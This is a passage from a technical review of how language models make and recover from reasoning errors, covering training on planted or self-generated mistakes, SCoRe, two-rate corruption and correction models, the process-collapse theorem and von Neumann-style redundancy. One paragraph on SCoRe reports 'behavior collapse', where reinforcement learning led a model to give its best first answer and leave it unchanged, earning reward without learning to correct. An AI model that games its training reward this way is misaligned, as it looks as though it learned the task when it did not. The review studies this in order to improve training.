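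The stage of training mattered a great deal. The table shows average accuracy over all the test sets, with a retry probability of 20%.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free data only | 91.8% |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2% |
| Error-free data, then LoRA on retry data | 85.2–92.9% |
| Error-free data, then full training on as much retry data | 96.9% |

Cruder errors also helped when they were infrequent. Ye and colleagues inserted the opening of a later step from the correct solution too early, then withdrew it. Doing this with a probability of 10% raised average accuracy to 95.5%, but when the probability was 50%, accuracy fell to 74.6%. Some of these steps were possible where they were inserted, so heavy training of this kind may teach a model to withdraw good steps.

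The contrast with Wu and colleagues' results probably has several causes. A model can spot a premature step by checking whether the quantities it needs are already in the text, and in retry data the withdrawal comes before a wrong number enters the chain. In multiplication, a model has to redo a calculation it just got wrong. Sudoku moves are easier to check than to find, and two of Wu and colleagues' three models gained more on Sudoku than on multiplication. Ye and colleagues also trained more, using retry data throughout or in a second full round, while Wu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned finished models. Finally, Ye and colleagues mainly measured final accuracy, which also rises if a model learns to avoid premature steps rather than correct them.

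LoRA worked for Tsui but failed for Ye and colleagues, perhaps because the models' earlier training data differed. Llama was trained on a vast range of ordinary text, which includes people correcting themselves, while the data for Ye and colleagues' models contained no corrections. Light fine-tuning may be able to bring out an existing ability but not create one.

### Supervised training on the model's own failures

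In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used real errors instead of planted ones. They had R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters attempt 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times each. They cut the failed attempts in half, sampled five new continuations from each first half and kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained the models on these continuations, with the first halves masked. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of fully successful attempts.

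| Model and benchmark | Before training | Successful attempts | Recovered failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, Minerva (mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Recovered failures did better in every row and on the other five benchmarks. But successful attempts already produced more than half of the gain in all four cases, and the extra 2.8 points for the 7B model on AIME equal less than one problem out of 30.

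It is also unclear how much of the extra gain comes from learning to recover. Recovered failures exist only for problems the model sometimes gets wrong, so this training set contains harder problems than the comparison set. And a first half that leads to a right answer within five tries is less likely than the others to contain a serious error, but Chen and colleagues did not check where the errors were.

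Their method rewards good continuations but doesn't directly discourage bad ones. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) does both by training on pairs of steps. After a wrong step, the model learns to prefer a step that corrects the error over the wrong step it would otherwise have written next.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

A fixed set of a model's mistakes goes out of date as training changes the mistakes it makes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) showed this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answered a mathematics problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again. During supervised training on pairs of wrong and right answers, it got better at correcting first attempts from before the training but worse at correcting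 its own new ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a different problem, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse. The model learned to give its best first answer and then leave it unchanged. In training, this earns as much reward as correcting a poor first answer, but it doesn't teach the model to correct mistakes.

The SCoRe method trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model is rewarded for its second answer and penalized if its first answers move away from those of the original model, so it has to improve by revising. In the second stage, both answers are rewarded, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore adds α to the reward, and the reverse change subtracts α.

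| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Supervised, on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after SCoRe it raised accuracy by 4.4. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, which accounts for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point improvement. Only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers, although the trained model had fewer to fix and corrected 14.5% of them, compared with just under 10% before training.

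SCoRe trains models to revise whole answers on request, while later work trains them to recover in the middle of a chain. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of standard reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts are right, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get 16 out of 16 attempts right about 85% of the time.

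Kim and colleagues took 2,147 problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they kept the opening of one wrong attempt, chosen so that the model would succeed from there about half the time, and ran reinforcement learning from that point. Rewards vary most when right and wrong continuations are about equally common.

Reinforcement learning on problems with wrong openings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the wrong openings reached 40.7%. But training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%, so most of the gain may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from practice with errors. Kim and colleagues' direct test of recovery is better evidence of what the errors added. As they gave the model longer wrong openings, its accuracy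 fell more slowly than that of the comparison models. The model also benefited less from correct openings, which suggests that it had become somewhat too likely to abandon correct reasoning.

A second round, using new failures from the improved model, brought further gains after the first had leveled off. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that old errors become less useful as a model changes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the same approach to safety, restarting reinforcement learning from a model's own unsafe reasoning.

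### Corrupting the internal state

Training on random errors can work well when the model can overwrite them. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a Transformer that reasons without writing text. Its task is to calculate every value in a network of quantities that depend on one another, using arithmetic modulo 23. The same layers run repeatedly, and each pass should fill in the values that depend on those already known. After each pass, the model converts its internal state into discrete symbols, including a number from 0 to 22 for each quantity, and starts the next pass from those symbols.

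During training, the researchers randomly changed some of the stored numbers with a small probability. The loss at each pass covers every value that should be known by then, so the model learns both to restore the changed numbers and to calculate new ones. The model trained on networks of up to 32 quantities and solved networks of up to 128 almost perfectly. A Transformer trained to write out its steps began to fail at around 40 quantities.

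A version without the random changes also did far better than the written chains, so most of that advantage comes from other parts of the design. Adding the changes brought the results from there to near-perfect, but they helped only when the repeated block had more layers. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers to repair old values before it calculates new ones.

Wu and colleagues also planted errors at random, with much less success. In a written chain, the wrong step stays in the context and the model has to override it. In Altabaa and colleagues' method, each pass can replace the wrong number, and training supplies the correct value every time. Supplying those values requires a known procedure for solving the problem, which ordinary reasoning tasks don't have. The paper reports only how often the model solved the whole network, so the results don't show whether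 it repaired its own errors as often as planted ones.

### Testing a trained model

Tests of a model trained on planted errors should include kinds of error that its training left out. Wu and colleagues found that training only on Sudoku moves that broke the rules did not teach a model to correct errors, and they had to add legal moves that the puzzle did not yet justify. If a model does well only on the kinds of error it trained on, it may have learned to recognize the output of the program that planted them.

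The test should also include natural errors from the trained model, not from the version before training. A tester can find the first wrong step in each failed chain and sample continuations from just after it, from just before it and from the question alone. If accuracy is much lower after the wrong step than before it, the written error is still making the model more likely to fail. If accuracy is near zero from all three points, the problem is too hard to test correction. Failed chains leave out the errors the model repaired, so the tester also needs to look for wrong steps in successful chains.

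A model that fails to correct a wrong answer may repeat it or switch to another wrong one, so it helps to record which happens. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) tracks this, along with how often the model changes a wrong answer to a right one and a right answer to a wrong one. Its training method raised the wrong-to-right rate of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions from about 29% to about 51%, while supervised training left it unchanged. On programming problems, however, Qwen3-8B's wrong-to-right rate fell even though its fresh attempts became more accurate. These rates come from the training problems, so they may not hold for new ones.

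A tester can measure harm by giving the model correct prefixes and counting how often it abandons them. *Search, Fail, Recover* grades every backtrack on a four-level scale from invalid to perfect, so a model gets no credit just for backtracking often.

Testing on clean prefixes also shows whether training improved recovery specifically or the model in general. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) makes this comparison for a system that finds documents through a series of searches, each depending on the last. One version trained only on correct histories, and the other trained on histories that included its own mistakes. The table shows how often each version made the right next choice.

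| Search history | Trained on correct histories | Trained on its own histories |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong document | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| One wrong document | 26.1% | 33.5% |
| Two or more | 20.0% | 24.2% |

Training a model on its own mistakes added 7.4 points after one wrong document but only 1.7 when the history was clean, so the training mostly helped the model recover from errors. Even with this training, a single wrong document cut the success rate by about half.

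## Predicting errors over long chains

An injection test shows how one error affects the rest of a chain. In a long chain, a model has many chances to make errors and to correct them, so predicting the outcome requires a formula that accounts for both, but the best-known formula omits correction.

### Exponential decay

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that in his slides he gave every new token some probability of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If that probability is e, a text of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The same formula can be applied to reasoning steps. With a 1% error rate per step, the probability that every step is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500 steps.

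The argument assumes that:

- every step has the same probability of error
- this probability doesn't depend on how earlier steps turned out
- the model never repairs an error
- any error makes the final answer wrong

Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and treats whether its assumptions hold as an empirical question.

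The probability that a chain contains no errors is the product of the terms (1 − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the probability that step i goes wrong when every earlier step was right. If eᵢ is constant, this probability decays exponentially with the chain's length, even if later errors depend on earlier ones. What happens after the first error doesn't affect the product, so clustering of later errors matters only if a chain can still reach the right answer after an error, as many can. *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in the chains of reasoning models had no connection to the final answer.

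Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of an error-free run falls to s after

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Less than one percentage point of extra accuracy makes the chain ten times as long.

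The formula can also estimate a model's error rate per step from the length of the chains it completes. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and add them in a single response, and found the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If the models repaired no errors, those lengths would imply error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per step. A model that made more errors but repaired most of them while thinking could reach the same lengths, so the test can't show whether a model makes few errors or repairs them.

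### Adding repair

The simplest model with repair puts the reasoning in one of two states, correct or wrong. At each step, a correct state turns wrong with probability a, the corruption rate, and a wrong state turns correct with probability r, the correction rate. If xₜ is the probability of a correct state after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)xₜ + r(1 − xₜ)

The first term covers chains that were correct and stayed correct, and the second covers chains that were wrong and recovered. Over many steps, xₜ settles at the value x* where corruption and correction balance. There a·x* = r(1 − x*), which gives

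x* = r / (a + r)

Subtracting x* from both sides of the first equation shows that each step multiplies the distance from x* by 1 − a − r. After t steps,

xₜ = x* + (1 − a − r)ᵗ(x₀ − x*)

A run with a clean prefix starts at x₀ = 1, and a run with an injected error starts at x₀ = 0. After t steps, the gap between them is (1 − a − r)ᵗ, the share of the error's initial effect that remains.

Suppose a = 0.01 and r = 0.10. The limit is 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, and each step removes 11% of the remaining gap.

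| Steps | No repair, clean start | Repair, clean start | Repair, injected error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 96.0% | 40.1% | 55.8 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 62.6% | 31.2 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 91.8% | 82.1% | 9.7 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.9% | 90.9% | under 0.1 |

The injected error has about 10% of its initial effect after 20 steps and almost none after 100. Without repair, the same corruption rate leaves only 37% of chains correct.

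Setting r = 0 reduces the formula to exponential decay, xₜ = (1 − a)ᵗx₀. An injected error is then permanent, and the gap shrinks only because the clean chains also go wrong.

The limit on accuracy over long chains depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the speed of recovery depends on their sum. With a = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the limit is still 91%, but an injected error keeps 80% of its effect after 20 steps. Two language models with the same accuracy on long chains could therefore recover at very different speeds in an injection test.

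A tester can estimate both rates by measuring accuracy t steps after a clean prefix and t steps after an altered one. If g is the gap between the two accuracies, then 1 − a − r is the t-th root of g, and x* is the accuracy after the injection divided by 1 − g. In the example, accuracy 20 steps after the injection is 82.1% and the gap is 9.7 points, so x* is 0.821/0.903, or 91%. The tester can then check whether rates estimated at one length predict accuracy at another.

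### Repeated revision

The same mathematics describes a language model that revises its whole answer several times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer stays right in a revision, and the critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Their formula for accuracy after t rounds is

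Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

where Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS. Substituting CL = 1 − a and CS = r turns Upp into r/(a + r) and α into 1 − a − r. This is the two-rate model, with a round of revision in place of a step.

They tested it on eight language models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from one round of revision, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same value, just as an injected error fades in the two-rate model.

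However, the experiment's design made constant rates more likely, because each revision used only the latest answer and mistakes from earlier rounds could not accumulate in the context. A chain of thought keeps all its earlier mistakes in the context, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues leave long chains of thought to future work.

Assuming constant rates can also give wrong predictions over many rounds, because some errors are easier to repair than others. Kumar and colleagues' figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash after SCoRe training imply that a revision makes 2.3% of right answers wrong and corrects 14.5% of wrong ones. With these rates, the two-rate model predicts that repeated revision raises accuracy from 60% to 86%. Accuracy is unlikely to rise that far, because revision fixes the easy errors first and the remaining wrong answers increasingly belong to problems the model can't solve.

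This effect can be large. Suppose a model can never repair half of its errors and has a 20% chance per step of repairing each of the others. The average correction rate starts at 10%. If it stayed there, the model would repair 88% of the errors within 20 steps, but it would actually repair 49%.

### Key tokens and accuracy cliffs

The corruption rate may vary too. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk because grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them. Only k of the n tokens are "key tokens", such as factual claims and logical operators, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge. If key tokens go wrong with probability p and the rest with a much smaller probability q, then

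P(correct) ≈ (1 − p)ᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The prediction depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the length of the text, n. If q is negligible and k reaches a maximum, reliability stops falling. If k grows with the square root of n, reliability falls more slowly than exponentially. With p = 1%, a text of 10,000 tokens would have 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls even more slowly, as a power of n.

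The evidence that k grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But if k is a fixed 9% of n, the decay is still exponential, only at a lower rate. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k, p and q together on one benchmark, so slower-than-exponential decay is still a hypothesis.

In repetitive tasks, accuracy falls faster than exponentially as the task gets longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a fixed alphabet, add long integers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

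Accuracy stayed near 100% for short problems and then collapsed. A constant error rate fitted none of the 19 combinations of model and task. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with

accuracy = exp(−β₀Nαᴺ⁻¹)

Here N is the length of the problem, β₀ is the basic error rate and α sets how fast the rate grows with length. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, accuracy is 95% at length 25, 81% at length 50 and 15% at length 100. If α were 1, the error rate would be constant and accuracy at length 100 would be 90%. The length at which accuracy fell to half ranged from 7 to 344. Other formulas with two parameters fit about as well, so the experiment supports a sharp drop in accuracy but not this particular equation.

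Hou and colleagues show that the error rate rises with length, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that errors at different steps are not independent. Independent errors would produce the same sharp drop in accuracy if every step became less reliable in a longer problem. This is plausible in the letter task, because each letter can be replaced without knowing the others, so a wrong letter doesn't make the next one wrong. The models also answered ten problems in each reply, so a problem of length 100 meant about 1,000 letters of output.

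Splitting the problem into parts let models handle longer problems before their accuracy dropped sharply. If the error rate were constant, doing 100 steps at once or 50 steps twice would make no difference. On the quantum task, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to half rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less, partly because it made mistakes when recombining the parts. When there were two parts and both were correct, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time.

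Every letter or digit in these tasks has to be right, so they don't refute the key-token model for ordinary prose. But they do show that it isn't safe to assume a constant or falling error rate for long exact calculations.

### Faulty steps and wrong states

A correct step can produce a wrong result if it starts from a wrong one. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a model has to sort a list by swapping neighboring numbers. The list is 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, and swapping the second and third numbers should give 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the model writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. It then correctly swaps the third and fourth numbers in the list it wrote and gets 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. The result is still wrong, because the same swap on the true list would have given 1, 4, 2, 3, 5.

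The first step here is faulty, and the second carries the wrong state forward. The same thing happened in the button problem. GPT-4o-mini correctly calculated half of 54 as 27, but its answer was wrong because it had carried forward an earlier error.

This distinction determines how to read Guo and colleagues' main figures on whether errors depend on earlier errors. They found errors in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after an error. The second figure presumably counts only new faulty steps. A correct swap in a wrong list always produces another wrong list, so if wrong lists counted as errors, the rate after an error would be close to 100% unless the model repaired the list.

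The other 91.1% is therefore not a correction rate. A correction rate has to compare the state with the true one, not with the state the model last wrote, and most steps after an error were sound but built on a wrong list. If 91.1% is used as the correction rate, with a = 0.031 and r = 0.911, the two-rate model predicts that about 97% of long chains end correctly, but GPT-4o solved only 13.9% of the sorting problems that needed 41 to 50 swaps.

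The jump from 3.1% to 8.9% also doesn't show that one error causes another. Guo and colleagues report a single pair of rates for all their traces. Suppose one model errs in 1% of steps and another in 9%, with each step independent of the others, and both write the same number of steps. Pooling them gives an error rate of 4.8% after a correct step and 8.2% after an error, because most errors come from the weaker model. Differences between problems can have the same effect.

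Guo and colleagues also find that errors become more common as the chain goes on. For GPT-4o on the sorting task, they estimate an error rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each step. At that rate, the chance of an error-free chain falls to 50% after about 22 steps and 14% after 45. A constant rate that also reached 50% at step 22 would give a 24% chance at step 45, well above GPT-4o's measured accuracy. The rising rate matches the measured accuracy closely, but they fitted it to the same data, so the match is not an independent test. A limit on output length may also have cut off some of the longest chains.

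### Errors in the history

Planting errors can show whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running total. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to the total.

They scored each update on its own, whether or not the total it started from was right. If the last total was wrong by 10 and the model added the next number correctly, the step counted as correct. The score therefore measures new errors and leaves out old ones that the model carries forward.

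When Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models answered without writing out any reasoning, nearly all of them got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfectly reliable at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each task separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The number of turns stayed the same, so context length can't explain the fall. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but also got worse when the history contained errors. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of 3.1% and 8.9% because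 the experimenters decided where the errors went.

Qwen3's thinking models kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the models approached each turn afresh because the test removed the thinking from earlier turns. The result therefore concerns errors in finished answers, not errors inside a chain of thought. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after flawed reasoning in earlier turns.

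Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. Removing old turns from the context worked better for Gemma 3 12B. This method suits a running total because only the latest value matters. It reduces new errors but doesn't correct a wrong total that remains in the context.

Von Recum and colleagues tested how errors add up within one chain by injecting them repeatedly. In the two-rate model, each injection makes the state wrong regardless of what came before, so five errors should do little more harm than one. That roughly holds for QwQ-32B, which did almost as well after five errors as after one. But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored about 18 points lower after five errors than after one, and the 7-billion-parameter version about 9 points lower. Earlier errors may have lowered these models' correction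 rates, or each error may have damaged a different part of the solution. The two-rate model can't represent either possibility because it has only one correct state and one wrong state.

The correction rate also seems to depend on the error's age. With constant rates, an early error should do less harm than a late one because it leaves more steps for repair. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in multi-turn tasks, but Jia and Mu found the reverse within single chains. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, expressions of doubt became much more common right after an injection and faded within about five sentences. If correction is most likely then, an error that survives those sentences has a good chance of lasting, since later steps have begun to build on it. The gap between clean and altered chains would then shrink quickly at first and level off above zero.

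For long chains, a tester should measure the correction rate at several distances from the error and with different numbers of earlier errors, because a single average will probably make recovery look easier than it is.

### The process-collapse theorem

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) presents a theorem under which every sufficiently long chain loses track of the correct line of reasoning. The theorem concerns the decision advantage ρ, which measures how well the model's state separates correct from incorrect lines of reasoning. It is defined as ρ = 1 − 2Pₑ, where Pₑ is the lowest possible error rate when using that state to guess whether a line is correct. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the guess is no better than chance.

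The theorem assumes that:

- the state can hold only a limited amount of information
- every step adds some randomness
- the reasoning follows one path, with no branching, backtracking or outside reset
- nothing outside the reasoning supplies information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty

It also needs a stronger assumption, called contraction. Take any two probability distributions over the model's states. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Contraction means that every step shrinks this distance to at most η times its previous value, for some fixed η below 1. After L steps,

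ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ηᴸ

The advantage therefore falls below any threshold τ after at most L* = ln(τ/ρ₀)/ln η steps, where ρ₀ is the starting advantage. With η = 0.95, ρ₀ = 1 and τ = 0.1, this takes at most 45 steps.

The proof takes only a few lines because most of it follows from assuming contraction. Liao doesn't derive this assumption from the Transformer architecture and describes it as an idealization.

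Accuracy need not collapse even where contraction holds. The two-rate model satisfies the assumption with η = 1 − a − r. With a = 0.01 and r = 0.10, the advantage falls below 0.1 after 20 steps, when 92% of chains with a clean start and 82% of those with an injected error are correct. It is then hard to tell from a chain's present state how it began, because most chains with an injected error have recovered.

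The theorem doesn't apply to a system that can re-read the question, because the question stays in the context word for word. If the context counts as part of the state, two different questions remain distinguishable after any number of steps, so the distance between them never shrinks and contraction fails. Otherwise, the question supplies outside information at every step, which the fourth assumption rules out. A calculator or a test of the answer also breaks the fourth assumption, because it brings in new information about what is correct. If the model then goes back to an earlier step, it breaks the third assumption as well.

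Even so, a model may not use the question well. In tests by Yang, Lee and colleagues, models followed unrelated openings even though the question was in the context throughout. This differs from the case the theorem describes, in which the information is no longer available.

Liao's experiments don't measure contraction in a language model. In the main one, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o chose moves in a text-based game, and regular resets helped them explore more rooms. The program stored each model's choice for a given room and set of actions and reused it whenever the same combination came up again. The choices therefore didn't depend on a growing chain of reasoning, which is the source of the problem in the theorem.

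The theorem is more relevant to an agent that repeatedly replaces its history with a summary and discards the original task. Each summary can lose a little information, which the agent could not recover from its context.

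## When redundancy can keep reasoning reliable

One defense against errors is to do the same work several times and compare the results, but whatever compares them can also make mistakes. In the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann found that a machine can be reliable even if every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors, provided the parts fail rarely enough.

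Von Neumann studied networks of simple switches, so applying his results to a chain of thought is an analogy. The analogy is useful because his theory specifies the conditions redundancy needs to work, and a chain of thought meets only some of them.

### When the vote counter fails too

Von Neumann's design corrects errors with a majority gate, which takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that appears at least twice. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works out when this helps. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two inputs are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three are, which has probability η³. The total probability that the majority is wrong is therefore 3η² − 2η³.

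The gate also flips its own output with probability ε. The output is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε = 1% and inputs are wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time and the output 3.7%. If three such independent outputs go into another majority gate, the error falls to 1.4%. After more rounds it settles at 1.03%. It can't go below 1%, because the last gate can fail even when all its inputs are correct. Without any voting, a value that passes through 100 gates in a row, each with the same 1% chance of flipping it, ends up wrong 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

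To find where the error settles, set the output error equal to η. One solution is always η = 1/2, where the signal is pure noise. The useful solution is

η* = ½[1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

η* is a real number below 1/2 only if ε is below 1/6 (16.7%), which is the error threshold for three-input voting. Below this threshold, repeated voting moves any starting error rate under 50% toward η*. If ε is above the threshold, each round of voting adds more errors than it removes, until the output is random.

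| Gate's own error rate, ε | Error after many rounds, η* |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

Redundancy helps little when the gate's error rate is just under the threshold. At 15%, the output's error rate settles at twice the gate's own. Sun extends the calculation to larger votes and finds higher thresholds, 23.3% for five inputs and 31.5% for eleven. But with any number of inputs, the output's error rate can't fall below that of the gate that counts the votes.

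### Correction between computations

So far the gates have only preserved a value. Computing with it is harder, because an operation can combine errors from several inputs. Suppose an operation has two inputs and gives a wrong result if either is wrong. If each input is wrong 1.03% of the time and the operation itself has a 1% error rate, the result is wrong 3.0% of the time. When such results become the inputs to further operations of the same kind, the error rate rises to 6.8% and then 13.9%. Taking a majority vote after every operation instead keeps the error rate at about 1.4%.

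Voting has to happen before errors build up, because it works only while most copies are still right. If the vote came only at the end in the example of 100 gates in a row, three separate copies would each be wrong 43% of the time, and even a perfect vote among them would be wrong 40% of the time. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) describes alternating between computing and correcting as the hallmark of von Neumann's construction.

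They also distinguish the threshold for preserving values from the threshold for computing with them. In von Neumann's original construction, the first was 1/6 but the second was only about 0.73%. Hajek and Weller later raised the second to 1/6 by using a different kind of gate for computing.

The overhead in extra gates is modest. For a computation of N operations that may fail with probability δ, Tan and colleagues give an overhead proportional to log(N/δ). Each operation can fail with a probability of only about δ/N, and every added copy cuts that probability by a roughly constant factor, so the number of copies grows with the logarithm. With δ = 1%, going from a thousand operations to a million multiplies the copies per operation by only 1.6. Von Neumann carried each value on a bundle of lines and read it from the bundle as a whole to get the error rate below that of a single gate.

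Redundancy also needs several routes from the input to the output. Sun presents a result of Evans and Schulman that limits how much information about an input can survive a noisy gate. If the gate has error rate ε, the share that survives is at most c = (1 − 2ε)², or 96% for a 1% error rate. Each further gate on the route multiplies this limit by c again. A gate with k inputs can make up for the loss by combining k routes, but only if ck is greater than 1. With three-input gates, therefore, no scheme can reliably compute functions of many inputs once ε exceeds 21.1%.

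If every step uses only the step before it, then k = 1 and nothing makes up for the information lost at each step. At a 1% error rate, at most 1.8% of one bit survives 100 steps. This resembles the contraction that Liao assumes in the process-collapse theorem. In a chain of thought, however, the model can also use the question and any earlier step.

### Reliable computation in a single sequence

Circuits can correct many values at once, whereas a model writes its reasoning one token at a time. Gács (1986) argued that reliable computation from unreliable parts must use massive parallelism, because stored information decays unless something maintains it. At each step, decay damages a fixed fraction of the stored symbols, but a machine with only one active part can repair only a fixed number of them.

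*A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) gets around this by assuming that storage is reliable. A Turing machine has one working part, the head, which moves along a tape and changes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. In the paper's version, a fault can make the head write the wrong symbol, enter the wrong internal state or move the wrong way, but symbols elsewhere on the tape stay as they are. This fairly describes a chain of thought, where a model can write a wrong step but the text already written doesn't change. The paper doesn't discuss language models, so the comparison is an analogy.

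Their machine protects itself in several ways:

- It stores each symbol of the original computation in a block of tape cells, and the input has to arrive in this encoded form.
- It carries out the main stages of each simulated step three times, records the results separately and changes the stored information only by a final majority vote.
- It labels each cell with its position in the block and with how far the work has progressed.
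- It makes the head zigzag over short distances, so that it finds inconsistent labels before it has gone far in the wrong direction, and then repairs them.

These measures handle short bursts of faults. A longer burst can scramble several blocks at once, so the machine simulates a second machine with the same program, which simulates a third, and so on. Each level handles larger and rarer bursts than the level below it. After a large burst, the lower level restores only the layout of the tape, and a higher level recovers the information.

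If ε is below some fixed positive limit, the machine gets the right result with probability at least 1 minus a constant multiple of ε, however long the computation is. A computation that would take t steps without faults takes longer by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of log t but more slowly than any positive power of t. The block size grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length.

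Serial reasoning can therefore be reliable in principle even though every step may fail. But the design relies on abilities that a model writing a chain of thought doesn't have. The head can overwrite a damaged cell, much as Altabaa and colleagues' model can replace its stored values, but a written chain of thought keeps its errors. The machine's program, which faults cannot alter, also makes it repeat and compare its work. A model may never check a step, or may check it by repeating the reasoning that produced the mistake.

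### What checks save

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) applies reliability theory to language models. It analyzes tasks of n dependent steps in which a wrong choice is permanent and nothing later reveals it. If the model can only repeat each step and compare the results, the number of calls to it has to grow as n log(n/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The same logarithmic factor appears in von Neumann's circuits. With a perfect check after every step, the number of calls grows only in proportion to n.

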